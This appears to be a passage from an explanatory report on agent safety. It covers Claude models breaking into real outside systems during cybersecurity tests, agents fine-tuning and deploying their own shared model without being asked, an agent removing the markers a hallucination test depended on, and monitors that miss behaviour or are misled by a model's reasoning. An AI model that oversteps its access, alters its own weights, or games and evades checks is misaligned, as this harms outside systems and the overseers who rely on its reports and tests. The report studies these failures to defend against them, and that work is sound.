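- **An internal research model** broke into systems unrelated to the test, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
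- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed as it learned more. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and their written reasoning often repeated this.

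By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The strongest evidence came from restarting Mythos 5 at points in the original test with edited clues about whether the systems were real. When the edits made it clearer that they were, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the clues were unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

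In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate could be different on real systems.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but some work needs internet access. In a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

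### What the usual protections leave uncovered

A sandbox is the broadest of the ordinary protections. It could have contained the AI Scientist's runaway processes and capped its storage. But a sandbox does not protect project files, passwords or anything else put inside it, and it does not make a program safe to use elsewhere. It can also have an unknown gap, as in the Claude tests. Testers could find some of these gaps by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run.

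Sandboxes can have bugs too. Anthropic's July report notes that OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that publishes sales totals needs to read the sales table but not to change it. With a read-only account, Lemkin's agent could not have deleted his data, whatever command it wrote. This protection is weaker when the job itself requires dangerous permissions. An agent that corrects invoices must be able to change them, so it can also change them wrongly. Least privilege also takes planning, because people don't always know in advance what an agent will need.

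Time limits stop runaway programs if they cover every process the agent started and are kept outside the files it can edit. They do little to prevent a deletion that takes a second, and stopping a program halfway can leave data in an inconsistent state. Spending limits cap the bill from paid services but not the harm that a cheap action can do. A limit of $50 per run still allows $5,000 of spending if an agent starts 100 runs, so total spending needs its own limit.

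Backups make many mistakes reversible, but anything added since the last backup may be lost, and an agent that can delete the database may also be able to delete its backups. Backups also can't reverse effects outside the system. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but that could not undo what the package had done on the 15 systems. People also need to know that the backup works. Lemkin could have restored the data, but at first he believed the agent's claim that there was no way to do it.

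### The cost of asking first

A scaffold can ask a person to approve actions that backups cannot reverse. If an agent runs 300 commands in a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take 50 minutes, and the agent may wait much longer when the person is away. If only three of those commands are irreversible, approving just those takes 30 seconds. Asking for approval of every command becomes impractical when agents work in parallel, as they do at OpenAI.

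A common objection to approval requests is that people stop reading them. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands is likely to approve the next one out of habit. This is a good reason to ask rarely, and a sandbox helps because most commands inside it can run without approval.

A scaffold can safely limit how often it asks for approval only if it can tell which commands are dangerous. A command such as `python cleanup.py` does not show what the script deletes, so even an attentive person might approve it. Requiring approval where the damage would occur is safer. For example, a database can require a person's confirmation before deleting a table, whichever program sends the request.

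A model can also screen the agent's actions. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The automatic checks in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions without asking the user, would have stopped two of them. New monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor given only commands and their results would avoid this problem but might be worse at distinguishing an authorised test from a real attack.

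## Unrequested self-modification and the limits placed on it

In most experiments on self-modification, researchers asked the agent to improve itself. An agent could also retrain its own model without being asked, because retraining looks like a good way to finish an ordinary task. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment where this happened.

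### A bug fix that replaced the model

Irregular, an AI security company, ran two copies of an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download and change). One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded the same stored weights.

The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a request to add a column with each rating minus 1.09 should produce this line:

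`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

At first, the application got none of the held-out requests right. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version.

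The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model. It fine-tuned that model (trained it further on new examples) and put the new version in place of the old one. From then on, the application used the modified weights, and every later session of the coding agent would too.

The diagnosis was reasonable, since the model lacked information about kelp. The result is not evidence that the agent wanted to change itself, because it was repairing a broken application that happened to use the same model. But the effects on later users don't depend on the reason for the change.

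### When agents chose to retrain

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when the application itself had a clear fix, such as a place in its prompt to add samples of kelp. The model's ability also mattered, with capable models proposing fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the project's files suggested it.

Agents were less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it. To complete it, an agent has to prepare suitable examples, run the training, check the result and get the application to load the new weights. A failure at any step can spoil the update. This unreliability provides some protection, but that protection will probably weaken as agents improve.

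Irregular designed the setting to make retraining possible and attractive. It chose a language the model could not know and gave the agent access to the weights, the training software and the route to deployment. Many coding agents run on models that users access over the internet and cannot retrain. The experiment shows that an agent can choose to retrain a model unprompted, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work. Irregular argues that the setting will become more common as organisations run their own open-weights models to save money and keep control of their data.

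### What the new model kept and lost

Irregular also demonstrated that after an agent trained the model, the model could repeat sensitive information from the training data, even when it could no longer read the file or database that the information came from. A company can restrict who opens a file, but if an agent trains the model on that file, anyone who can use the model may be able to extract its contents. Deleting the file afterwards does not remove the information from the weights.

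In the other demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal behaviour the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original repair.

A bad answer usually affects one user, and the next call starts from the same weights, but a change to the weights affects every later call until someone reverses it. The damage can also be hard to find, because the tests used to approve the change usually concern the job that prompted it. A test of kelp queries, for example, would show whether the application had improved at kelp, but not whether the model had stopped refusing certain requests.

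General testing helps but can easily miss a rare fault. If a modified model misbehaves on one request in 1,000, a company that tests it on 500 typical requests has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. At 10,000 requests a day, the fault would then appear about ten times a day. A larger test would be more likely to catch this fault, but no test can include every behaviour that training might have changed.

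An average over several modified agents can hide the same kind of damage. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that losses of ability tended to concentrate in a few self-improvement runs. If nine runs gain 5 points each and the tenth loses 30, the average still rises by 1.5 points. That average is useful for judging the method, but a company has to know whether the agent it is about to use came from the bad run.

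### Safety before and after agents change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents became less safe as they improved at their work, an effect they call misevolution. They looked at changes to the agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of model calls an agent uses to produce an answer).

In one memory experiment, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those notes in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search rearranged another agent's model calls to raise its score on HumanEval. Shao and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction to each changed agent, telling the memory agent to treat its notes as references only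 and telling the part of the workflow that combined the answers to pay attention to safety.

| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

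The weights stayed the same in both experiments, and the agents had practised only on ordinary programming. In the memory experiment, refusals fell by 45 points but harmful requests succeeded only 20 points more often, so harm increased less than the fall in refusals suggests. Some of the effect may also come from putting a lot of text about coding in the prompt, regardless of what the agent had learned.

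The workflow result has a simpler explanation. The new workflow made three attempts at each request and chose among them, and Shao and colleagues found that this choice could favour a more detailed but unsafe answer. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow always chose a non-refusal when it had one, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). That is close to the measured 5.6%, although repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. A scaffold edit that looks harmless can therefore greatly reduce refusals.

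Changes to the weights also reduced safety. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All of them became less safe, and the decline was gradual when the researchers tracked it over 200 training steps. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

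Memory can instead change an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. Safety was measured with only ten test queries, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

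The tool experiment is harder to interpret. An agent first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then handled a similar task that could be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere. Eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Shao and colleagues did not compare this with agents that wrote new code for the second task. Since models often write insecure code, the result doesn't establish that reusing a tool made the agents less safe.

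Other studies have found similar losses of safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three families of models fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-improvement. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded more often after the agents had stored experience from only harmless tasks. No model recovered its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in experiments that ran beyond 800 steps.

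*SEABench* (2026) counts safety failures in both self-improving agents and agents that did not change. Self-improving agents had 1,105 failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while unchanged agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (24%). Self-improvement made failures about a third more common, but unchanged agents also failed often. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

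These studies differ too much to give a typical loss of safety, and some tested old models. But they fairly consistently show that an agent improving only at its tasks can become less safe, even without harmful training data.

### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all, and how any modified version is evaluated and approved. A company could let an agent train an experimental copy but require separate permission to deploy it. The agent could still propose retraining as the fix for the kelp application, but it could not on its own change the model that everyone else uses.

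The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Agents proposed fine-tuning less often when they lacked the tools and weights, so withholding access should reduce unrequested changes, but it would also prevent useful ones. Separate permissions still allow retraining, though they depend on an approver who can tell a good model from a bad one.

Human approval is more practical here than for ordinary commands. An agent would replace its model only occasionally, so spending an hour reviewing each new model need not slow the work much. However, the approver can't read the weights and has to rely on test results and records of the training data. An agent that needed this approval would also no longer be self-evolving as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines the term, because a self-evolving agent decides when and what to modify without a person approving each step.

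The agent should also have no way to edit the evaluator. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed the markers that a hallucination test depended on. If the evaluator runs on the same model as the agent, retraining that model changes the evaluator even if the agent never edits its code. An evaluator with separate, fixed weights avoids this.

### Comparing an update with a safer one

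An evaluator that the agent cannot tamper with can still miss what matters. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple game in which an agent must reach a destination without disturbing some sushi. Four versions of the agent's program reached the destination with the same score and in the same number of steps, but two of them disturbed the sushi. A check based only on the score and the number of steps cannot tell the four apart, wherever its pass mark is set.

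DoppelVet therefore looks at behaviour before the agent keeps an update. It searches for another update that gets the same results on the existing check but behaves differently. It runs both from the same starting point, and a judge model decides whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. The judge compares them twice, reversing the order the second time, because models can favour whichever option comes first. If the search finds no suitable alternative, or the judge's two answers disagree, the agent stays as it was.

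Duan and colleagues tested this over ten rounds of updates, beginning with 464 small programs for games like the sushi one.

| Check before keeping an update | Runs that kept a harmful update | Safety fell at some point | Safety was lower at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game results only | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| A judge reads each update's behaviour by itself | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| Four critics read each update's behaviour by itself | 12.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
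| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

DoppelVet also kept about 90% of the safe updates, so it did not succeed by rejecting everything. This is strong evidence for the method in small games where the computer can run every possible program. The gain also depends on the judge. In a separate test on the games, the comparison greatly improved how well GPT-4.1 separated harmful updates from safe ones, but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, which was already nearly perfect without it.

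The method helped much less with written memories for customer-service agents. Agents broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations when DoppelVet chose their memories, compared with 40 when the original check did. That difference could be due to chance. Duan and colleagues did not test changes to a model's weights. Making an alternative in that case would require training a second model, which would take far more resources.

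Simpler checks can help too. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn these copies into tools. Qwen3-235B refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69.0% when told to assess the project's safety first. The test used only malicious projects, so it does not show how often the agent would refuse harmless ones.

### Records and rollback

When a check fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund problem to a single event because they had kept logs and tested the agent every ten rounds. If they had only had the starting and final agents to compare, they would have known that safety had fallen but not why.

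DoppelVet is designed to record, for every accepted update, the agent's previous state, the alternative, the scores and the results of the checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves each agent and its line of descent. For a change to the weights, a useful record would also include the training data and settings, because the difference between two sets of weights is hard to interpret. Such records make an investigation possible, but these experiments did not measure how much safer the records make an agent.

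Rollback restores an earlier version when a problem appears. DoppelVet also includes it, but Duan and colleagues switched it off for the ten-round test, so the good results came from the check before each update. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* recommends combining rollback with small edits and independent tests. The tests should cover both what an update is meant to change and what it should leave alone. If a shop has changed its refund policy, restoring an agent's old memory could bring back the outdated policy along with the agent's earlier caution.

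Restoring one component may also fail to undo its effects elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) discusses a proposed quarantine that stops an agent from retrieving a bad skill again but does not repair skills the agent has already derived from it. Restoring a model's old weights has the same limitation, because programs the modified model wrote remain. It also cannot take back sensitive information the model has already given to a user. A record of what was derived from the component at least identifies which later tools and agents need checking.

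### Whether to pursue full self-improvement

AI companies don't agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others include only a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes that people have for years used models to write code for the next generation of models. Most of the disagreement is about AI systems designing one successor after another with little human involvement.

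*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The company still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Some people also hope that automated researchers would find better ways to make models follow human intentions.

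Pachocki argues that AI companies should slow down because none has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Companies often monitor an agent by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Both abilities make *SEABench*'s proposed remedy, monitoring reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour, less reliable. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement.

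Kahn considers the argument circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument could still be right if defensive research gains more from each new model than attackers do. But many safety researchers doubt that safety would keep pace with other abilities, and the studies of misevolution are a reason to take that doubt seriously.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that covers both observed and expected speed-ups. In an amended S-1 securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Counting expected progress gives an earlier warning, but outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations. Meeting the threshold does not mean that Claude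 can improve itself without people.

Others want to stop before AI systems reach that point. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that progress will accelerate as AI does more of the research, because it works much faster than people. He told the Associated Press that pursuing this was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Elon Musk appears more willing to continue. According to ABC News, he said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models.

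In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. One of the main objections, given in the headline of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026), is that the act would criminalize AI that already exists. The article also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Under a broad definition of self-improvement, that ban could also cover a programmer who uses a model to fix training code. A ban on AI systems training and deploying their own successors without human approval would not cover that work, but regulators would need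 to decide how much approval is enough.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, argue that self-improvement could also be aimed at safety, by searching for changes that make an agent more reliable or easier to inspect rather than changes that raise its coding score. This is plausible, since the agents that became less safe had mostly been improving at tasks that did not reward safety. But their hallucination experiment suggests that such a search can also reward an agent for disabling the safety test.

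A safety test can instead serve as a veto. A search could reward better programming but discard any version that refuses fewer harmful requests than its parent. Because a higher safety score would earn no reward, the search would be less likely to favour agents that exploit flaws in the test. The veto would still miss any harmful behaviour that the test did not cover.
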